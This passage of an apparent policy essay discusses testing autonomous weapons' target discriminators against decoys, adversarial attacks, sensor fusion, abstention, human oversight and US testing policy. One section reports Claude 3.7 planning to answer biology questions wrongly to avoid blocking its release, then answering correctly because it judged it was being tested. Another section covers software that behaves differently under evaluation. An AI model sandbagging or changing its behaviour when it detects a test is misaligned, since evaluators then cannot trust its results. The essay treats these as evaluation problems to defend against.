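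Real opponents have limited money, knowledge and time, although this objection is right about an opponent with no such limits. A spare launcher costs as much as a working one, so few armies would use many of them as decoys. In May 2026 Russia launched nearly 40 times as many drones as missiles at Ukraine, although ballistic missiles were much more likely to get through. Missiles cost more and take longer to make, so Russia could not simply switch to its most effective weapon.

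An opponent's budget can also change which deception is worst. Suppose he has $1 million and wants to draw as many attacks as possible. If decoy A costs $5,000 and fools the discriminator 2% of the time, he can buy 200 copies, which will draw about four attacks. If decoy B costs $50,000 and fools it 40% of the time, he can buy 20 copies, which will draw about eight. But if B cost $200,000, he could buy only five copies, which would draw about two attacks. Decoy A would then be the greater threat to the weapon's supply of missiles, even though B fools the discriminator 20 times as often.

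Testers should separate the cost of finding a deception from the cost of copying it. A pattern that defeats a classifier might take a laboratory 1,000 days to find, at $500 a day. If the opponent prints it on 10,000 vehicles, the $500,000 comes to $50 per vehicle, and he can give the pattern to his allies for free. Littlewood and colleagues similarly noted that one computer break-in can make many later ones easy. The difficulty of finding the first successful deception therefore protects a classifier much less in a long war than in a single raid.

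Limits on the opponent's knowledge are less dependable, because the opponent may capture a copy of the weapon. It is safer to let the red team use a copy too, unless the weapon's owner has a specific reason to think the opponent will not capture one.

Testers need estimates of all these limits, and an intelligence service can get them wrong, as American analysts did with Iraq's decoys in 1991. Testers can allow for such mistakes by setting the opponent's budget well above the best estimate. They can also publish the error rate at several budgets to show whether a small mistake in the estimate would greatly change the result.

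The cheapest deceptions may also be the most harmful. If an opponent can make a bus resemble a launcher with $100 of paint and sheet metal, cost will hardly deter him. The limit on the worst-case error rate should therefore be far lower for altered civilian vehicles than for decoys, which mainly waste the attacker's missiles.

A requirement could then be specific enough to test. For example, it might allow the weapon to attack no more than one in 20 copies of any decoy that ten people with a captured weapon could design in three months and build for less than $20,000 each. Testers can hire ten people and give them the weapon and three months to design such a decoy. But one team's failure would be weak evidence that the next would fail. If each team had the same independent chance of success, 29 teams in a row would have to fail before the testers could be 95% confident that this chance was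 below 10%.

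## Narrower uses, second sensors and refusing to decide

An opponent with enough time and money will probably find some decoy that fools a weapon built to hunt any launcher anywhere. The weapon's owner can instead claim that it is reliable only under tighter limits. The weapon might search only where there is little else to hit, attack only when a second sensor agrees, or refuse to decide in doubtful cases. Testers still have to check these narrower claims, because an opponent can try to defeat each one.

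### Choosing where the weapon may search

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the CAPTOR mine as an example of a restricted weapon in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021). The mine, which entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water, where it listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. It ignored surface ships. There was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were and kept away. The mine's safety depended partly on recognizing targets, but mostly on its location.

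The earlier search among 1,000 objects shows the same effect. The discriminator flagged 1% of the 920 civilian vehicles, or about nine. In a stretch of desert with the same launchers and decoys but only 20 civilian vehicles, it would flag 0.2 civilian vehicles on average, though it would be no better at recognising them. It would still flag 30 decoys, because the opponent puts decoys wherever the launchers are, so only 39% of its flags would be launchers.

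A claim restricted in this way therefore needs evidence about the place as well as the weapon. Someone has to count the civilian objects in the area at the hours when the weapon would search, and show that the weapon stays inside that area. The count goes out of date quickly, since refugees may take a new road and the opponent may drive launchers into a town. If five civilian vehicles enter the area every hour, a weapon will encounter two or three new ones in a half-hour search and 50 in a ten-hour search.

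Work describes a weapon that the Pentagon gave up for this reason. After the 1991 Gulf War, engineers developed a small loitering munition called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area after a shorter flight. It did well in tests, but defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong object was too high, especially in larger areas or on longer searches. A data link to an operator could have helped, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

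At sea, the search area grows even faster with time. The Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and then searched everywhere the ship could have gone since launch. A ship moving at 55 km/h can be anywhere within 14 kilometres after 15 minutes and within 28 kilometres after half an hour, so the search area quadruples. Any merchant ship in that area is at risk too. A seeker that homes on military radar ignores nearly all civilian vehicles wherever it searches, but an opponent can switch on a false transmitter.

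Restricting the area also does not guarantee that designers know what will go wrong there. Most self-driving cars in the United States have operated in San Francisco. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, attributes 83% of their crashes in the 2023 data to apparent false detections and unexpected actions by other people. Developers had not anticipated either cause before they put the cars on the road.

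### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system had the job of stopping incoming missiles, but its batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Incoming missiles seem an ideal restricted target, because they carry nobody and fly in ways that few other objects do. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and a Pentagon advisory committee, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

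The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the coded radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault that the cockpit did not display. The crew could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it. They also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

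Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but no one was hurt.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before a launch. On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an Iraqi missile, and its headquarters accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

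There was no missile behind the track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. According to the official summary, headquarters ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a missile, hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

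Investigators of the Tornado's loss weighed the causes differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the attack, but it also criticised the software's description of an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had based that description on missiles worldwide, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought it should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. The board also found that if the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

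Patriot's restriction covered the type of target, not the airspace. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days within radar coverage of some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The two losses were about one in 20,000 sorties, but Hawley counts them as two of 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* includes the F-16 and counts three of 12.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing else flies there, so letting a computer run the battle made sense. Patriot used the same approach but had to work in crowded skies. Evidence that a discriminator is safe in empty skies can't support its use in crowded ones, even against the same type of target. One of the Defense Science Board's remedies was to give returning aircraft safe corridors, which would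 again narrow the conditions in which the system has to work.

Iraq did nothing to cause these errors, but an opponent who learned about the false tracks or the broad missile description could have tried to exploit them. Air defences still hit friendly aircraft. Kuwaiti units shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

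### Requiring two sensors to agree

Suppose a weapon attacks only if its camera and its radar both identify a target, and each sensor is wrong about 1% of decoys. If their errors are independent, the two are wrong together about 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that 0.5% of decoys fool both sensors through a shared cause, and that 1% of the rest fool each sensor independently. The joint error rate is

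0.5% + (99.5% × 0.01%) = 0.51%

That is 51 times as high. Halving each sensor's independent error rate would hardly help, since it would only bring the total down to 0.50%.

The operators at Karbala treated two reports with a shared cause as independent. There were about 4,000 friendly sorties for every Iraqi missile. Suppose a missile report is 1,000 times as likely when the object is a missile as when it is an aircraft. After one report, the odds of a missile are 1 to 4. A second, independent report would raise them to 250 to 1, but one that repeats the same error would leave them at 1 to 4.

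An opponent can also create the shared cause deliberately, by putting a heater and radar reflectors inside the same dummy launcher. If each sensor misclassifies 1% of decoys, both could be wrong about the same 1%. To measure the joint error rate, testers have to show the same decoys to both sensors at once and count how many fool both. Showing that fewer than one decoy in 1,000 does so takes 2,995 independent trials without a joint error. Multiplying two separately measured error rates takes far fewer trials, but it assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which the testers still need to establish.

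A red team can look for shared weaknesses more directly by designing decoys against the camera and trying them on the radar, doing the reverse, and then designing some against both. *RAID* (2025) describes a similar experiment on seven programs that detect AI-generated images. Pictures altered to fool one program always had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one of the other six. Attacks mostly carried over between programs with similar network designs, which is a reason not to run the same kind of network behind both sensors. But these programs all examined the same digital pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how a camera and a radar would respond to the same physical dummy.

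Testers also have to measure the dependence under attack. *TriScore* (2026) combines three signals to detect unusual pictures. On one network, several signals were correlated on ordinary pictures but much less so on attacked ones. On the others, the correlations were weak on ordinary pictures and weak to moderate under attack. None of the attacks was designed to defeat the combination, so an opponent who targeted all three signals might make them fail together more often.

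Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more launchers. If each sensor finds 95% of launchers and their misses are independent, both find only about 90%, and an opponent who wants to hide a launcher has to defeat only one of them. A second sensor also has its own blind spots. Cummings notes that Waymo's cars have hit poles and gates and driven into flooded roads despite carrying laser rangefinders, which cannot measure the depth of water and can miss long, thin objects.

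### Letting the discriminator refuse

Abstention is the discriminator's refusal to decide, which leaves the object unattacked or passes it to a person. Two numbers describe how well it works:

coverage = cases decided / all cases

error rate among accepted cases = wrong decisions / cases decided

In the earlier search, the discriminator classified all 1,000 objects and got about 40 wrong. The table shows what might happen if it left the objects it was least confident about unclassified. The figures in the second and third rows are invented.

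| Objects refused | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error rate among accepted cases | Launchers attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 | 4.0% | 19 | 67% |
| 100 | 90% | 12 | 1.3% | 14 | 44% |
| 300 | 70% | 4 | 0.6% | 8 | 33% |

Refusing to decide on 300 objects cuts the error rate among accepted cases to 0.6%, but the weapon attacks fewer than half of the launchers, and a third of its attacks are still wrong. The error rate looks low because, like overall accuracy, it includes the many civilian vehicles that the weapon correctly leaves alone, so testers should also report the last two columns.

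Abstention removes errors only if the discriminator is unsure when it is wrong. Suppose one classifier would misclassify 100 of 1,000 decoys but refuses to decide on 90 of those, while another would misclassify 60 but refuses only 10 of them. The second is more accurate, but it lets through 50 errors and the first lets through 10. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that several leading forms of adversarial training made classifiers harder to fool but worse at ranking their own uncertainty, so refusal could miss more of the remaining errors. Their own training method, which also tries to keep the classifier's uncertainty stable under attack, gave a better balance between robustness and uncertainty ranking.

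To refuse a new kind of decoy, the software has to detect that the decoy is unfamiliar. Researchers often test detectors of unfamiliar pictures by measuring how often they rate a randomly chosen familiar picture as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered unfamiliar pictures to look familiar to the detectors, changing each pixel by no more than about 3% of the brightness range. Four common detectors fell to between 3% and 6%, so they nearly always rated the altered pictures as more familiar than the truly familiar ones.

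Their own detector adds random noise to 25 copies of each picture and checks how steady the score is. Its best version reached 59% against the same attack. When they set it to accept 95% of familiar pictures, it still accepted 82% of the disguised ones. The attack targeted only the underlying score, so an attacker who adapted to the complete method might do better.

Other recent results are similar. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), an attack cut a detector's rating from above 75% to between 21% and 34%, and a defence brought it back to between 59% and 76%. The drop in the rating can also understate the damage. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a strong attack lowered the rating by only 6.72% but doubled the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepted. These results show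 that a detector's performance on unaltered pictures doesn't predict its performance against an opponent. However, all the attacks altered digital pictures, so how often a physical decoy would pass as familiar remains untested here.

### An opponent who wants a refusal

An opponent can also try to make the weapon refuse everything. Stoica and colleagues tested this by making familiar pictures look unfamiliar, and the same four detectors fell to between 21% and 28%. Hanging odd-looking nets on every vehicle might have a similar effect on a battlefield. Another way is to interfere with training. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes earlier work in which poisoned training data caused a system to refuse many inputs, making it less useful or more dependent on people. It also describes a way to train a model to be unsure about chosen kinds of input while still labelling them correctly,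 so a test of accuracy alone would miss the interference.

If the weapon passes refused objects to a person, the opponent can overwhelm that person. An analyst who needs two minutes per object can review 100 in just over three hours, but 600 would take 20 hours.

This failure harms civilians less directly than a false engagement, because a weapon that abstains does not attack anyone, but the launchers that survive can do severe harm. If an air defence system abstains, a warhead may reach a city. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often too little time to get permission. He considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

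If refusals leave a weapon idle, commanders may also switch them off or use artillery that discriminates less. A claim that relies on abstention therefore needs a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate. The red team should attack both, first by looking for decoys that the discriminator accepts with confidence and then by trying to make it refuse real launchers.

### What a person adds

Asking a person to confirm each attack adds a check with its own error rate. The chance of a wrong attack is the chance that the software flags the wrong object, multiplied by the chance that the person approves it *after the software has flagged it*. In the earlier search, the software flagged 39 wrong objects. A person who rejected 80% of those would let about eight attacks go ahead, while one who rejected 20% would let through about 31.

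People make errors without software too. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those mistakes. People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and shot it down, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* notes that the display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out from successive readings. It also cites later studies that attribute the error more to information overload and awkward displays than to the crew's expectation of an attack.

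Hawley considers automation bias a major cause of the Patriot shootings. The Army had taught crews to trust the software. Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for keeping track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Kogler's shooters also relied too much on an imperfect aid when they could not see well.

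The Patriot cases show that this bias can kill, but two wrong engagements out of 11 don't measure its size, because that would require knowing how many false tracks the crews rejected. Testers can measure it by planting errors in the software's labels. Suppose one group of operators sees 100 decoys without the labels and calls ten of them launchers, while a similar group, told that the software has flagged all 100 as launchers, calls 35 of them launchers. The labels have then added 25 mistakes, and the second group's 35% is the figure to use in the calculation above.

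A person is most useful when they have information that the decoy does not affect, such as a flight plan or a view from another drone. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such information. The captain of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had some, but its sources were unreliable. In December 2024 his crew shot down an American F/A-18 that they had mistaken for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's data link and IFF system had been failing, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. Others called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored or did not hear the calls. The investigators still held the captain responsible, because they thought the information available to him, taken together, should have stopped him.

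Time also limits the check. Cummings argues that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully, and that the effort should go into testing and certifying them beforehand. This is convincing for a missile one minute away, but much less so for a parked launcher that a second drone could inspect. Testers should therefore time the whole check, including the call to headquarters or the second drone's flight. If the check takes longer than the engagement allows, they should assess the weapon as if it were autonomous. Hawley took a similar view of Patriot, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

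## Who would check the evidence, and against what written condition

Suppose a weapon may search only one stretch of desert, needs two sensors to agree, and passes doubtful objects to a person. Its owner has to defend separate claims about the traffic there, the errors the sensors share, the weapon's choice of which objects to pass on, and the person's judgement. Engineers set out such claims in an assurance case, a structured written argument that links each claim to its evidence and to known objections.

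### Claims, evidence and objections

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for assurance cases about autonomous systems that use machine learning. They did the work for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Each case starts from a top claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", which is usually too vague to test directly. The writer breaks it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support or refute directly.

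Every step in the breakdown needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. For example, a company that tested version 3.0 of its software and wants to field version 3.1 can rely on the old results only if it can justify the side claim that both versions react to decoys the same way. If the company merely asserts this, the writer should label the side claim as an assumption.

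Bloomfield and colleagues call the objections defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as 20 trials in which a net made the weapon attack 12 lorries. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as finding that all 3,000 test pictures show the same inflatable launcher. The claim might still be true, but the pictures would no longer support it much. One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, which is an argument that the claim is false. A red team would probably write a harsher one than the developer.

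An assurance case does not strengthen weak evidence, and a long one can hide a bad step. Doubts about its sub-claims also add up. If an assessor thinks that each of five necessary sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. To keep the total at 5%, the assessor would need to be 99% sure of each. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for calculating overall confidence are still a research topic, and they expect assessors in many cases to settle for a verdict such as "adequate".

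### A case for a weapon that hunts launchers

Suppose the top claim has two parts, both limited to version 3.1 searching an agreed desert area by day for up to half an hour. The first is that it attacks no more than one in 20 copies of any decoy the opponent can build for under $20,000. The second is that no more than one in 200 of its attacks hits a civilian vehicle. A short case for this claim might look like this.

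| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded objection |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers the harm that matters | Review by lawyers and commanders who did not write it | It ignores people standing near a real launcher |
| The weapon rarely attacks known decoys | 59 passes without an attack for each design | All the copies came from one maker |
| The opponent cannot build a much better decoy within his budget | Ten people with a copy of the weapon failed to do so in three months | The opponent may have an idea that they did not |
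| Few attacks hit civilian vehicles | 598 test attacks that hit none, and traffic counts in the area | Refugees may take a new road |
| The fielded weapon matches the tested one | A check of the software when crews load it | A replacement camera may produce different images |

The weakest part of the case is the claim about what the opponent can build, because one red team's failure to fool the discriminator is weak evidence that the next would fail too. Passing more tests against known decoys would not strengthen that claim.

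The owner could instead claim only that the weapon resists the designs in the test. The trials would support this claim much better, but a commander would then have to judge whether the enemy has other designs. That judgement depends on intelligence about the enemy, and the case should record who made it.

### From a promise to a condition

Amodei named no test when he wrote that AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A little over three months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defined reliability for national security AI as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition is conventional, but somebody still has to write down the required performance and the conditions. The example below does so for the launcher-hunting weapon.

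| Term | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Attacks on launchers, by day, in a mapped desert area | Officials apply desert results to a town |
| Named errors and limits | Attacks on at most 5% of copies of any decoy design, and civilian vehicles in at most 1 in 200 attacks; at least 80% of launchers found | A weapon passes by never firing, or because easy decoys hide its errors on a good one |
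| Confidence level | 95% for each limit | Ten clean trials count as proof |
| Red team's access and budget | A working copy, ten people, three months, $20,000 per decoy | A weekend's effort counts as a search |
| Who picks the deceptions | The red team, without telling the developer | The developer picks decoys its software already rejects |
| What counts as failure | Any decision to attack a wrong object, even if an operator stops it | Testers reclassify awkward results afterwards |
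| Who signs | The head of an office that neither builds nor buys the weapon | Nobody answers for the decision |
| How long approval lasts | Three months or 50 attacks, whichever comes first | Approval outlasts the decoys in the test |
| What voids it | A new software version, an unfamiliar decoy that works, or the capture of a weapon | Officials rely on results that no longer apply |

Permitted use is hard to define. Tan describes a swarm of drones that a brigade launches against a particular formation of tanks. The sighting is 20 minutes old at launch, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks. If they may, testers need to measure how well the drones recognise a lone tank half hidden under trees, which is harder than recognising a formation in the open.

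A time limit on the approval gives poor protection by itself against an adaptive opponent. If, as assumed earlier, the opponent needs an average of 26 weeks to find a decoy that works 40% of the time, the expected error rate in the encounters he sets up rises from 2% to 5% in about two weeks. Officials can hardly renew an approval that often, so it would be more practical to allow a limited number of attacks and have inspectors find out what the weapon hit before allowing more.

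If every software change cancels the approval, engineers may put off security repairs. The signing office could accept a small change after repeating a fixed set of trials, if it records why it considers the two versions equivalent. The enemy capturing a weapon is a weaker reason to cancel approval if the red team had a copy from the start. The condition should also specify what happens when approval lapses, for example that an operator must approve each target until the weapon passes again.

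A condition like this stops the developer from tightening the standard after the weapon passes and the customer from loosening it because a war has started. It also means a commander would not have to telephone a company for permission, an arrangement Michael found unworkable.

### Secret results

The Pentagon tells the public very little about how it applies its rules. In 2023 a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department was still mostly unwilling to share information.

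Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of error rates for each decoy would show an opponent which one to build. But if outsiders learn nothing about the testing, they cannot tell whether a skilled red team attacked the discriminator for three months or someone spent an afternoon testing it against one inflatable decoy.

The department could publish the terms of the condition, the number of decoy designs, the size of the red team, the result and the name of the person who signed. It could keep the designs and the separate error rates secret, and congressional auditors with security clearances could read the secret material.

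The testing office can also prove later that nobody rewrote the plan to suit the results. Before the trials, it publishes a short digital fingerprint of the plan, produced by a standard program. Outsiders cannot work out the plan from the fingerprint, provided that the office has added some random text to prevent guessing. Any later change, even to a single character, would produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint would not show whether the plan was good, but an auditor could use it years later to confirm that the testers analysed the data they had promised to analyse, which nobody could do for the 1997 missile defence flight.

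### Developers who train on the test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) notes that some smartphones contain software that boosts performance during common benchmarks. The developer of a discriminator can get a similarly inflated score without cheating. Engineers who see which test pictures their software got wrong will naturally correct those errors, and the next score will overstate how well the software handles new decoys.

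An office that did not build the software should keep the test pictures and physical decoys secret, run the software on its own machines, and tell the developer only whether the software passed. If the developer needs to know why it failed, the office can release some of the test cases the software got wrong and stop using them in the test.

Even if the developer learns only whether it passed or failed, it gains an advantage from unlimited attempts. Suppose the requirement is an error rate below 1 in 100, and a version passes if it completes 299 fresh trials without an error. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with an error rate of exactly 1 in 100, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To hold the overall risk to 5% across 20 attempts, the office would have to require 597 clean trials each time. It therefore has to log every submission, including those that the developer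 withdraws.

Physical decoys are harder to keep secret than pictures, because the developer's staff may be on the range and the weapon's sensors record the decoys. The office could keep a dozen unused designs, use three in each test and have its red team replace those three. This would cost far less for ground decoys than for the balloons in a missile defence flight, but it requires a permanent red team rather than one hired for a single test.

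### Software that behaves differently during a test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after a firmware update, and the rejection was delayed by several months to make detection less likely. Kovařík and colleagues give both examples, along with one in which nobody intended to deceive. Researchers wanted to prevent digital organisms from replicating quickly, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes.

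Something similar could happen to a discriminator if engineers keep choosing the version that does best on one range. The software might come to rely on the range's pale gravel, or on the concrete pad under every dummy launcher. It would then reject dummies on the range and attack them elsewhere. A dishonest contractor could get the same result by making the software stricter at the range's GPS coordinates.

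Language models can also recognise a test from its content. In an early example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high score on a set of biology questions would prevent its release. It planned to answer some incorrectly, then reasoned that this was probably a test of its behaviour and submitted correct answers. This matters for targeting because the US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in its 2026 war with Iran, according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*.

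Kovařík and colleagues calculate how convincing a clean test record would be with and without this problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI model is malicious, and that a malicious model would misbehave at random in 1% of tasks. If a malicious model cannot recognise tests, 1,000 clean tests lower the chance that the model is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. If it always recognises a test and behaves well, the chance stays at 50%. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the chance falls only to about 47%.

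Software can recognise a test it has never seen, so sealing the test does not solve this. Testers have to make the trial resemble real use. They can feed the software sensor recordings from the field with decoys added, hide the true date and position, and put dummies along the route of an ordinary exercise without warning the crew. They can also place the same dummy on the range and somewhere unfamiliar, and treat a large difference between the two scores as a warning. An independent office with custody of the code can look for instructions that depend on place or date, but it cannot find such a dependence just by reading a neural network's weights, as the search for planted triggers showed.

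### A vendor who cannot see how its model is used

Anthropic could not see the prompts the department gave to Claude, so it could not tell whether the department was keeping to any condition. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 limits vendors further by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation arrangements.

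The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, saw "no other interpretation" than that it came from the dispute (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

A vendor therefore cannot keep a switch to enforce its condition. But the memorandum does not forbid the government from giving a vendor information. An office with security clearances could keep the weapon's logs and report to the vendor every three months. Each report would give the software version in use, the number of attacks, the number of objects hit that inspectors had identified, how many of those were wrong targets, and whether any voiding event had occurred. The vendor would learn whether the condition still held without learning where the targets were.

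If the condition no longer held, the vendor could do little except refuse the next contract. The vendor may also be unable to get the condition into a contract, because the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A condition in law or in the Pentagon's own directive would not depend on a vendor's bargaining power.

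### Who could do the checking in the United States

President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the only one available to outsiders.

The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and robust. It sets no error rate and does not mention decoys. It required the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, but they may keep some of these methods secret. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, subject to funding.

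A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth a letter about the update, asking how the department would guard against manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm" (Gallego, 2026). He pointed out that an ally might withdraw American access to its bases after such an incident, which gives an adversary a reason to provoke one. A test programme that used only decoys meant to waste missiles would miss this danger. The written condition therefore needs a separate limit for altered civilian vehicles and friendly units.

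In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing reviews into law. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries". It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These provisions will become binding only if Congress keeps them in the final act.

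The incident record could be the most statistically useful of these measures, because it would begin to supply the service history that assessors need to justify prior confidence in a new discriminator. Near misses are probably much more common than wrong attacks, so including them would make the record grow faster than recording wrong attacks alone. But it would omit every decoy that nobody recognised as a decoy.

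DOT&E is the most natural body to sign the condition, because it neither buys nor builds the weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. If the office could pay for six three-month red-team exercises a year now, a cut of that size would leave it with two. Congress could reject the cut, but without money for red teams, the duty to test against adaptive adversaries would have little effect.

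The Pentagon has also lost people who could help find out what a weapon hit. Shoker and Dorsey cite the Pentagon's own report that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to reduce civilian harm, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

In September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will want these weapons. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for careers in robotics, powers to buy equipment and the choice of a commander, but none for testing. The command should supply troops and data for the trials, but somebody else should sign the result because the command's purpose is to field unmanned systems quickly.

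Lawmakers and analysts also disagree about which software the rules should cover. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to count command software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets by itself. The scope affects what testers examine because, if software at a headquarters decides that an object is a launcher and sends a simple drone to its coordinates, a test of the drone alone would leave out the discriminator.

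### International talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016 and was still debating a draft text in 2025. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Tan wrote in mid-2026 that the talks had not achieved their main goals, partly because countries disagree about how to define such weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that a growing number of states and organisations were calling for regulation or a ban.

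The two largest military powers have also talked to each other. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to the US treasury secretary, quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

That principle does not say what the human has to be able to do. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. An international rule could be more specific without revealing any decoys. For instance, it could require each state to declare that an office independent of the developer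 had tested a weapon against a red team, and to state how long the approval lasts. Other states could not easily verify the declaration, but they could ask for the test plan's fingerprint and the name of the office.

### Who has to prove what

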